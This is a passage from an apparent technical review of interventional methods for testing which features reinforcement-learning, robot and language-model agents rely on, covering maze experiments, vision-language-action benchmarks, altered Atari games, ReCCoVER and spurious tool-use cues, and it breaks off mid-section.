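Even 8% is probably too high. The same calculation for a pill on the right gives an impossible −0.041, so the two floors cannot have been exactly equally common in the sample. If 53% of the floors pointed left, both calculations give about 2%. The last row of the table also suggests a lower figure. On sand, agent A went right with probability 0.987 regardless of the pill, so it went left in little more than 1% of mazes with the pill on the left.

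According to the report's text, agent A's training paired sand with left and grass with right, but the results table shows agent A going left on grass. The labels must be reversed in one of the two, but this does not affect the conclusion that agent A follows the floor.

Moving the pill showed only that agent A relied on some feature other than the pill. Déletang and colleagues had to intervene separately on the floor to identify that feature. If changing the floor had made no difference either, they would have had to think of another feature to test.

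### Memory, location and a key

A different T-shaped maze tests whether an agent remembers a cue. A grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end holds the reward. The agent can see only one tile around its body, so the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn. The agent could store the cue in memory, or it could walk along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, then turn towards the nearest wall, as agents in the Frozen T-Maze used their route in place of the signal.

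Déletang and colleagues trained one network with internal memory and one without, then pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor:

| Probability of reaching the correct end | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| After grass, left alone | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| After sand, left alone | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| After grass, pushed | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| After sand, pushed | 0.996 | 0.004 |

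The push changes the agent's position without changing the cue it saw, and only the agent without memory then goes to the wrong end.

The next test compares how reliably two agents collect a reward in each quadrant of a square room. One agent was trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and the other with the reward only in the southern quadrant. The first agent collected the reward with a probability of at least 0.985 in every quadrant. The second agent's probabilities were 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. Reporting only its average, 0.61, would hide both its near-perfect result in the south and its much lower one in the north.

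Déletang and colleagues attribute the decline to distance from the southern quadrant. That fits the low figure in the north, but the east and west are equally far from the south, and their figures differ by 20 percentage points. With about 250 rollouts for each quadrant, chance is unlikely to explain this gap, so the agent must also have learned something that favours the west.

The key-and-door test checks whether the state of a door affects the reward through an intermediate step, the agent's decision to fetch a key. The reward lies behind the door, which is sometimes closed, and the key opens it. Agent A had trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones.

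| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took the key: gets the reward | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Agent left the key: gets the reward | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| Analyst makes it take the key: gets the reward | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Analyst stops it taking the key: gets the reward | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Analyst closes the door: takes the key | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Analyst opens the door: takes the key | 0.513 | 0.996 |

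Agent A succeeds slightly more often when it doesn't take the key, so observation alone makes the key look useless. The door confounds this comparison, because agent A almost never leaves the key unless the door is open, and then it doesn't need the key. When the analyst stops agent A from taking the key, its success rate falls by about half.

The effect along the path from door to key to reward is the product of the effects of the two links. For agent A it is

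(0.998 − 0.513) × (0.979 − 0.497) = 0.485 × 0.482 = 0.2338

The door makes almost no difference to whether agent B takes the key (0.0014). Agent A therefore responds to the door through the key, while agent B fetches the key regardless of the door.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the success rate without the key averages over open and closed doors. The effect would be close to 0.485 when the door is closed, since the key is then essential, and close to zero when it is open. Agent A does not lose 23 percentage points of success when the door is open, since its success rate then is 0.995. The probabilities of taking the key, 0.998 and 0.513, describe the agent's response to the door more directly.

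In another case, an agent takes a red pill from a room with one gate open, and the analyst asks which pill it would have taken had the other gate been open. The analyst cannot rerun the episode but knows that all such agents prefer either red or green, and concludes that it would have taken red with probability 0.992. This answer depends on the assumed population of agents, which excludes any that take the nearest pill regardless of color.

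In the last case, two agents step left or right together, one leading and the other usually copying it. Watching them leaves the probability that blue is the leader at 0.5. If the analyst forces red to go left, that probability rises to 0.823 when blue goes right and falls to 0.361 when blue also goes left. One match is weak evidence that blue is the follower, because blue would go left half the time by chance if it were leading. Five matches in a row would lower the probability that blue is the leader to about 5%.

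### What makes a test valid

Several recent experiments on vision-language-action models illustrate the conditions a test has to meet. These models are neural networks that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a named object in a basket.

The intervention has to make the rival hypotheses predict different behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six of these models by swapping the requested object with another one. Five of them almost always reached for the place where the object had been in training. This shows that they did not follow the object, but there are two explanations. The familiar scene might have triggered a memorized movement, or the instruction might have. A further test kept the scene unchanged and requested a different object,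 which separates all three possibilities:

| What selects the destination | Requested object moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Place used in the original task | Place used in the original task |
| The instruction, through a remembered place | Same place as above | Training place of the new object |
| The object's visible position | Its new position | The new object's current position |

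Three of the models acted according to the current scene. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been during training.

The analyst should also change only one feature, which is hard because the change can also make the input unfamiliar. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave SmolVLA an empty instruction in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, and its success on tasks with distinctive scenes fell from 89.2% to zero in 500 episodes. The model may need the information in the instruction, or an empty instruction may disrupt it because its training included none. A better test is to give it a familiar instruction for another task in the same scene, which changes the information without making the input unfamiliar.

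The altered scene has to remain solvable if the analyst judges the agent by its score. Stopping an agent from taking the key makes every episode with a closed door impossible, so the analyst can't learn anything about its policy from a low score there. Agent B's total of 0.334 combines these episodes with open-door episodes in which it could have succeeded but did not. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) includes a test that is unsolvable by design because the instruction names an object that is not in the scene. A robot fails this test whether it understood the instruction or ignored it.

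An impossible task can still be informative if the analyst records what the agent does. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the bottle was removed, the arm still moved to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. The robot would have scored zero whatever it did, but its movement is evidence that it was not checking for the bottle.

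Recording an agent's actions is also useful when the task is solvable. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed as well as whether the robot finished the task. On one group of tasks with moved objects, SmolVLA's gripper first closed on the right object in 88.8% of episodes, but SmolVLA completed none of them. The completion rate alone would have suggested that it could not find the object.

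Even a record of actions needs a careful scoring rule. The model π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, but in two of the five tasks the object's new position was also the usual place of an object from another task, so the robot might have gone there from habit. Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases in their later analysis, which left 29.

A comparison agent known to use the feature shows whether the intervention works. In the grass-and-sand maze, this was agent B, which followed the pill wherever the analyst put it. If agent B had also failed, agent A's failure might have meant only that moving the pill made the maze confusing. In the memory test, the comparison agent was the network without memory, which could carry the cue down the corridor only by using the feature being tested.

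A sham intervention rules out the opposite error, in which any disturbance would have produced the effect. Grant and colleagues recorded a network's internal activity while a physical robot arm put a soft toy in a bowl, then inserted that activity while the instruction was to stack blocks. They also did the reverse. The table shows how often the arm performed the task from the recording:

| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
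|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity inserted | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing inserted | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activity of equal size inserted | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The random insertions disturbed the network by the same amount but almost never made it perform the other task, so the effect depends on the content of the recording.

Finally, the analyst should report uncertainty, which Déletang and colleagues acknowledge they did not do beyond giving the number of rollouts. Readers can work out some of it themselves. With the imaginary rollouts included, 250 successes in 250 attempts give 251/252, or 0.996, the highest estimate that about 250 rollouts can produce. Where this figure recurs, the agent never failed, but its true failure rate could still be about 1%. By contrast, agent B's success rate of 0.445 after leaving the key must come from very few rollouts, because it almost always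 took the key. The imaginary rollouts alone would pull that estimate towards 0.5.

Grant and colleagues give 95% intervals for their physical robot of 87.1% to 100% for 26 successes out of 26, and 50.0% to 83.5% for 18 out of 26. These intervals describe only the one network tested. Training with a different seed might produce a network that relies on something else, as happened with the colour preferences of the maze agents. Only testing more networks can show how often that occurs.

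### When a null result misleads

If changing a feature makes no difference, the agent may not use it, but it may also have another cue that leads to the same action. Consider a car at a junction where the traffic light is red and the car in front is braking. The table shows what four possible policies would do:

| Scene | Brakes for either cue | Brakes only for the light | Needs both cues | Brakes at every junction |
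|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, car in front braking | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| No red light, car in front braking | Brake | Drive on | Drive on | Brake |
| Red light, car in front not braking | Brake | Brake | Drive on | Brake |
| Neither cue | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | Brake |

If a policy brakes when either of two cues is present, removing one cue at a time from an ordinary scene that contains both will not change its behavior. It also won't change the behavior of a policy that brakes at every junction and uses neither cue. Removing both cues together distinguishes the two policies, because only the second will still brake.

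The policy that brakes for either cue relies on the light under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it responds to the light whenever the car in front is not braking. A test in which the car in front is always braking cannot detect this.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the same problem for experiments on neural network internals, using a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle.

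Mueller recommends adding causes where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present. In the driving example, adding a red light to a junction with neither cue reveals a policy that brakes for either one. Adding cues one at a time misses a policy that brakes only when both are present, but removing either cue from a junction with both reveals it.

An agent sometimes relies on one cue only when another is absent. For example, a driving agent might normally follow the vehicle in front and respond to the traffic light only when no vehicle is ahead. The analyst then has to remove the vehicle before testing whether the light affects the agent. Mueller notes that in practice the effects of several causes in a neural network often add up, so removing one usually has at least a small effect.

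The number of joint tests grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Testing them singly and in pairs takes 55 interventions, but would miss an agent's reliance on three cues that can each replace the other two.

Research on birds had the same problem. *A magnet attached to the forehead disrupts magnetic compass orientation* reports that studies that attached magnets to birds tended to find no effect on navigation when the birds could also use other cues, such as the sun. Those results cannot show that birds ignore the Earth's magnetic field, or even that the magnets worked. Testing whether the magnets worked would require removing the other cues.

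### Redundant cues in robots

A robot can often identify its task from either the instruction or the arrangement of objects. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording the instruction reduced success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, less than most other changes did. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the more robust models, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%. A robot that understands the new wording should perform as before, but so should one that ignores instructions, so the small effect does not show whether a robot understands them.

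In follow-up tests, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well without an instruction as with one on tasks where each target object comes with its own arrangement of other objects. When Fei and colleagues requested a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

The model does use instructions in some scenes. In the tests by Grant and colleagues, an empty instruction lowered its success from 100% to 96% on those tasks, but from 98% to 12% on tasks that all share one scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave robots the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 97% of episodes when only the instruction identified the task, and in 0–1% when the arrangement of objects also identified it. A single network trained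 on both kinds of scene showed the same pattern, so whether it relies on the instruction depends on the scene.

Putting two cues in conflict shows which one the agent follows, but the other may still have some influence. In the scenes with distinctive arrangements, π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 28% of Xie and Alanwar's episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in the other 42%. For the same reason, agent A's choices in the grass-and-sand maze do not show that it cannot use the pill. To test that, the analyst would have to remove the information in the floor, for example by using a neutral surface, and see whether the agent then goes to the pill.

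Zhang and colleagues found a losing cue of this kind by intervening inside π0.5. The words of the instruction can affect its movements by two routes. They can help the network locate the named object in the camera image, or they can influence the choice of movement directly. The experimenters blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper first closed on the correct object:

| | Object in a new place | Object in its usual place |
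|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 of 200 | – |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 | – |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 | 199 of 200 |

Blocking the direct route makes almost no difference in familiar scenes, so a test limited to those scenes would suggest that the route is unimportant. Moving the object shows that the route was steering the arm towards the object's old position. The network could already locate the moved object to some extent, but the direct route often overrode that information. With the route blocked, the network still failed in 136 of 200 episodes, so the override explains only some of the failures.

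A simpler joint intervention is to cover a robot's cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the camera that views the whole scene, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes, using the camera on the robot's wrist. Blacking out both cameras reduced success almost to zero, so the wrist camera was supplying much of what the robots needed. Fei and colleagues did not test blacking out only the wrist camera, so their results don't show how well the scene camera could have replaced it.

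Joint tests can also confirm that a feature has no effect. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned a robot policy on images with a coloured square in one corner. Each of ten colours identified one task, and the square always matched the instruction during training. When the two conflicted in the test, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without the square. On its own, this result could mean that the instruction took priority over the square.

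Xie and Alanwar therefore also made the instruction unreadable, leaving the square as the only readable cue of the two. The policy carried out the task indicated by the square in 7–8% of episodes, compared with 3–6% for the policy that had never seen the square. The square therefore had almost no influence even without the instruction competing with it. They think the policy never learned to use the square because the instruction already gave the network what it needed.

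### The analyst's part

Déletang and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding the right hypotheses and experiments. People have to supply both, which can be very laborious. In the grass-and-sand maze, anyone looking at the screen could guess that the floor mattered. But the analyst might never think of a feature such as a slight difference in brightness or the number of steps since the start, and a test doesn't show whether the agent relies on features that nobody varied.

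One advantage of relying on people is that the explanations use concepts people understand, such as "it follows the floor", rather than the activity of individual neurons. Déletang and colleagues expect the same method to work for language models, although they think suitable hypotheses and interventions would be harder to find. They do not know how to automate the process.

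## Testing agents by altering video games

Agents that play the video game Pong had learned to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle, a feature that researchers had not thought to test. In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The agent controls the right paddle, and the game's program controls the left one, moving it up or down toward the height of the ball. The left paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can position its own paddle by tracking the left paddle instead of the ball.

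In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this by reading the rules an agent had learned. Their agents, SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), receive a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size, instead of the image. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from this information, and the experimenters convert the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow.

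In the Pong tree, the action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found a correlation above 0.99 between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

### What the importance maps missed

An importance map, also called a saliency map, colours each part of the screen by how strongly it affects a network's output. Delfosse and colleagues made these maps for ordinary deep networks that had learned Pong from the screen image with PPO or DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, but they didn't show what the network used each one for. An agent that watched the ball to hit it and the opponent's paddle to aim past it would be expected to produce these highlights, but so could one that inferred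 the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

Two altered versions of the game were more informative. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it, so the opponent's height doesn't indicate the ball's height while the ball approaches the agent. Against the invisible opponent, both the deep networks and the SCoBots did about as badly as random play. The frozen opponent also caused large drops in performance. It is the better test because hiding a paddle that was on the screen throughout training could disrupt a network even if it had been tracking the ball, whereas freezing the paddle doesn't change how any object looks.

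Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects. The resulting agents played well whether or not it was visible, by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to catch. An agent could therefore win the game without seeing the opponent.

In the original game, tracking the opponent's paddle is a sound strategy because the opponent always follows the ball. The paddle is a spurious feature only if the agent should also be able to play against opponents that move differently.

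### Turning saliency maps into predictions

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already questioned whether saliency maps could explain an agent's behaviour. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what an agent was doing, but only three came with any further experiment. One claim about Pong was that an agent attended to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". None of the Pong claims they quote suggested that an agent used its opponent to locate the ball.

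They tested three types of map:

- A Jacobian map measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly.
- A perturbation map blurs one small patch of the image at a time and measures the effect on the policy.
- An object map covers a whole object with the background colour and measures the effect on the estimated values of the actions.

All three types intervene on pixels, which can produce an image that the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The game then draws the new screen as usual.

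The researchers first rewrote each explanation in a standard form, which says that a certain feature is salient, so the agent has learned to recognize something, and this produces a certain behaviour. They used this to predict how the saliency map should look after a change to the game, then made the change and compared the actual map with the prediction. The agents had trained on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, an on-policy algorithm.

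In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. One saliency map highlighted the gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle left too did not restore it. The highlight depended on where the tunnel was, so it was not evidence that the agent recognized tunnels in general.

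In Amidar, the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player, so perhaps the agent was using the score to track its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the alteration. But the highlight on the score stayed much the same under every alteration, so the maps could not have been used to predict which ones would do more harm.

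According to the paper's text, changes in saliency and reward were significantly correlated for only one of these alterations, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four when object maps were used. Even so, the largest correlation for these maps was 0.274, so changes in saliency account for at most about 7.5% of the variation in the changes in reward. The p-values also appear to have been calculated as if about 1,000 consecutive time steps were independent observations, which exaggerates the evidence.

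The third test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. In perturbation maps of ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations between distance and saliency of -0.19 to -0.32 for the five enemies. When the experimenters changed the enemies' positions, the correlation shrank to -0.13 for one enemy and was indistinguishable from zero for the other four, so changing the distance had little or no effect on saliency.

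The tunnel and enemy tests compared one map with another, so they do not establish how the agent plays. The agent might still send the ball through a tunnel on the left, and finding out would require recording where the ball goes. Only the score test measured how the agent played. It showed that the agent relied on the score display in some way, as the map suggested, but not that it used the number to find its route.

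Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. In Pong, the maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, so someone looking at them could have thought to freeze it.

### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the original Atari games is not public, which makes it hard to change their rules. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that changes a game by overwriting numbers in its memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 contain the colours of the cars, and setting these cells to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line with one another.

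Some changes take more work. Pong stores the opponent's position in memory cells 21 and 50, but the program recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect. To freeze the opponent, HackAtari compares the ball's position at successive steps to tell which way it is moving. Whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, the tool resets the opponent to its position when it hit the ball.

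The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224 variations of over 33 games. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and then tested them on HackAtari variations.

 *JAXtari* (2026) takes a different approach and rebuilds the games in a form that is faster to run and easier to modify.

To check that agents could do well in the altered games, Delfosse and colleagues trained some PPO agents on those games themselves, for 10 million frames:

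| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the altered game | Trained and tested on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | -12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, agent can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

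PPO could learn the altered versions of the first three games, so the low scores in the middle column reflect what the agents had learned from the originals. In the last two games, PPO scored zero even after training on the altered version, so the agents' zeros are not evidence that they had relied on a misleading cue. People found both of these altered versions easier than the originals.

### The comparison with human players

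Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used HackAtari for a much larger study. They tested six kinds of deep network that learn from pixels: DQN and three variants of it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once. They also tested several kinds of agent that receive information about objects, including SCoBots. All the agents trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames and some of the object-based ones for 40 million.

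The main comparison covered 17 games. The paper lists 32 variations, and a figure caption gives the same number, but one sentence mistakenly says there are 30.

To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues calculated the change in performance relative to random play:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the altered one. In Pong, random play scores -20.6 in both versions. PPO's score fell from 18 to -15 when the opponent froze, so its lead over random play shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of -85%.

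Every kind of agent did worse overall on the altered games. SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20%, and IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average. Scores did not fall in every case, and PPO's raw score, for example, rose in six of the 32 variations.

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis includes 128, though one passage gives 134. The table shows average scores before and after the change for some of the games:

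| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 19 → -15 | 18 → -15 | 9 → 6 | -15 → -12 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
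| Bank Heist, two extra police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games, but did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep networks generally lost more.

SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine of the 15. The two kinds of object-based agent coped well with new colours, partly because they received lists of objects instead of images. A list of positions and sizes does not change when an object changes colour. In ordinary Breakout these agents scored only 38 and 21, far below PPO's 391, but they kept those scores when the paddle and ball turned red. Changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in most games.

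Object information may also weaken the Pong shortcut. The scores of PPO agents that saw the objects with the background removed fell only from 18 to 12 when the opponent froze. But some of these agents were trained for less time, so the input may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

### What a lower score establishes

An agent might score lower on an altered game only because the game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore focus on simplifications, which they define as changes that do not make people perform worse. If people find Freeway easier once the cars have stopped, an agent's failure there must be at least partly due to the agent.

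The human results support this for most of the 15 games. Ms. Pac-Man doesn't meet the definition because people's scores fell by about a third, although the paper suggests that fatigue may have contributed. Bank Heist is also doubtful because the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player.

The comparison was also less equal than it looks. The participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The participants all played the original first, so practice could have raised their later scores. A sample instruction page also described the change to players ("All cars are stopped"), and the agents had no such help. There were only about eight or nine people per game, and most were beginners whose scores had little room to fall. In Pong, people improved from -15 to -12, but they still lost heavily, and their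 score on the altered game was close to PPO's -15.

The choice of games also favours the conclusion. Blüml and colleagues selected variations that most agents played badly and that people were expected to play well. The results show that such cases are easy to find, but the share of failures among these 15 games cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail on simplified games in general.

Even a perfect human comparison would not rule out the possibility that the altered screen disrupts the network because it looks unfamiliar. People have seen balls of many colours, but a red ball may be new to a network trained with only one colour. Under the definition of reliance from Everitt and colleagues, a network that fails when the ball turns red relies on the ball's colour, because changing the colour changes what the network does. That differs from using the colour to choose the right action,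 as the Pong agents used the opponent's paddle.

The two explanations predict different mistakes. An agent that tracks its opponent should move its paddle to the height of the frozen one, while a disrupted network might move its paddle anywhere. Recording where the agent's paddle goes would therefore help more than the score in telling the two explanations apart.

Comparing several changes to the same game also helps show which features an agent relies on. When all of Breakout's bricks turned red, PPO's score rose slightly, from 391 to 413, but when the paddle and ball turned red, it fell to 4. PPO's problem therefore had to do with the appearance of the paddle or ball, rather than with unfamiliar colours in general. The same conclusion doesn't follow for i-DQN, whose score fell from 259 to 103 with red bricks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*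 (2025) makes this kind of comparison fairer by recolouring either Breakout's bricks or the score display and the wall above them, so that the two changes affect a similar number of pixels.

In other games, it is hard to tell from the scores what the agents relied on. HackAtari can stop all the cars in Freeway in two ways, which differ in where the cars stand. PPO scored 39 in the version labelled "stop all cars edge" and 8 in the one labelled "stop all cars", while IMPALA scored 11 and 35 respectively. PPO may have learned to wait for nearby cars to pass, in which case it could wait forever beside a parked one, but the scores alone cannot confirm this. In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields one pixel to the right reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels reduced it to 475. These drops show that DQN's play was brittle, but not whether it relied on a shortcut.

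Kangaroo illustrates a different problem. The player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her baby at the top of the screen, but Delfosse and colleagues found that an agent can earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. An agent that has correctly learned to punch monkeys for points will score nothing once they are removed, even if it perceives the game perfectly. It fails because the reward did not match what the designers wanted. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the baby, SCoBots learned to complete the level.

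### Finding the feature with ReCCoVER

To identify the feature behind a failure, an analyst can change one feature at a time and check whether an agent that ignores some of the features does better. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, combine these two steps in an algorithm that looks for causal confusion before anyone puts an agent to use. It works as follows:

1. Find the critical states, which are those that the agent values more than any state it could reach in one step. Formally, V(s) > V(s′) for every such next state s′, where V is the expected return under the agent's policy. These are typically moments when the agent is about to complete part of its task.
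2. Train one network that contains a separate policy for each chosen subset of features, as de Haan and colleagues did, but by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.
3. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value and keep the result if the agent has rarely or never seen it. The novelty of a state is 1/√n if it occurred n times in the agent's recorded experience, and 1 if it never occurred. The experiments required a novelty above 0.9. A state seen twice has a novelty of only 0.71, so this kept states that had occurred once at most.
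4. Run the original policy and the subset policies from the altered state for a few steps. If the original does much worse than one of the others, flag the critical state.
5. Examine the flagged cases by hand, decide in which part of the environment the problem arises, and recommend the features used by the more successful policy there.

The comparison in the fourth step distinguishes failures caused by a spurious correlation from failures caused by an impossible task. If the change makes the goal unreachable, every policy fails and the algorithm flags nothing. If a policy that ignores a certain feature succeeds where the original fails, the task was possible and that feature is a likely cause of the failure.

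Gajcin and Dusparic tested the algorithm in two small gridworlds. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The researchers added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so the agent had to rely on the description.

ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and tried an average of 8.8 changes in each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi had arrived and needed to drop the passenger off. Changing the destination in these states made the agent fail, while a policy that saw the destination and ignored the description succeeded. ReCCoVER did not flag the states in which the taxi was picking up the passenger, because the destination doesn't matter at that point.

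In the second gridworld, the agent drives behind another vehicle towards a traffic light. Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the colour of the light during training, so the agent learned to copy the vehicle in front. ReCCoVER flagged one of the two critical states, the one at the light. If the light was red but the vehicle ahead drove on, the agent followed it through, while a policy that ignored the other vehicle's action stopped.

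Ignoring the vehicle ahead would be dangerous away from red lights, where the agent has to watch it to avoid a collision. The recommendation was therefore to ignore the vehicle's action only at a red light. This is more precise than removing an input altogether, because a feature that is misleading in one situation can be useful in another.

The experimenters then trained new agents according to the recommendations, and ReCCoVER flagged none of their critical states. But in the traffic task, the experimenters also changed the training environment so that the other vehicle sometimes ran red lights. This weakened the correlation directly, so the choice of features may not fully explain the improvement.

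Both tests were easy because Gajcin and Dusparic had created the confusion themselves and knew which features to include among the candidates. The taxi task has five features, which give 32 possible subsets, and they trained policies for four of them. The traffic task has six features and 64 subsets, and they used three. They describe the work as exploratory and acknowledge that it needs to become more scalable and less manual.

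In an Atari game, the method would first need a list of objects. SCoBots have such a list, and Delfosse and colleagues had made a similar comparison by hand when they removed the opponent from the list. The SCoBots without the opponent succeeded in the altered Pong where the original ones failed. This showed that the altered game was winnable and that the original SCoBots failed because of their reliance on the opponent.

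ReCCoVER's definition of a critical state could also miss important failures. Gajcin and Dusparic motivate it with the example of a self-driving car that must react correctly when it is about to crash. But such a state is unlikely to be a local maximum of value, because the value rises once the car avoids the collision. The algorithm would then never test what the car was responding to at that moment.

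## Testing what language-model agents respond to

A language-model agent works on a task in steps. At each step, a language model reads the record so far, which contains the instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its actions. It then writes either an answer or a call to a tool, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. Because the agent's observations are text, it might rely on features such as a phrase in the request, a file name or an error message.

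Text is easier to alter than an Atari game, because an analyst can delete a sentence, replace a file or rewrite a tool's output without knowing which memory cell stores which variable. Changing only one feature is harder, because rewording a sentence can also change its length and tone, as happened with the edited answers used to train reward models. Redundant cues are a problem here too, because deleting a fact may have no effect if the agent has read it elsewhere.

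### A cue that triggers needless searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these difficulties by adding an invented feature to finished questions. Their training set contained 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematical questions, for which Python helps. They added the feature, an irrelevant cue, to every question of one kind and to none of the other.

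Three of the cues suggested searching: a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. The other three suggested code: the header of a notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the tag "CODE".

Each cue had its own training run, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), sampled eight attempts at each question and made the choices in the better attempts more likely. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. When the cue accompanied the factual questions, searching often helped. No maths question had the cue, so the agent never saw the cue on a question where searching was useless.

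After training, the agents answered identical questions with and without the cue. The measure of reliance is the difference in the rate of tool calls:

ΔTool = P(calls the tool | question with cue) − P(calls the tool | same question without cue)

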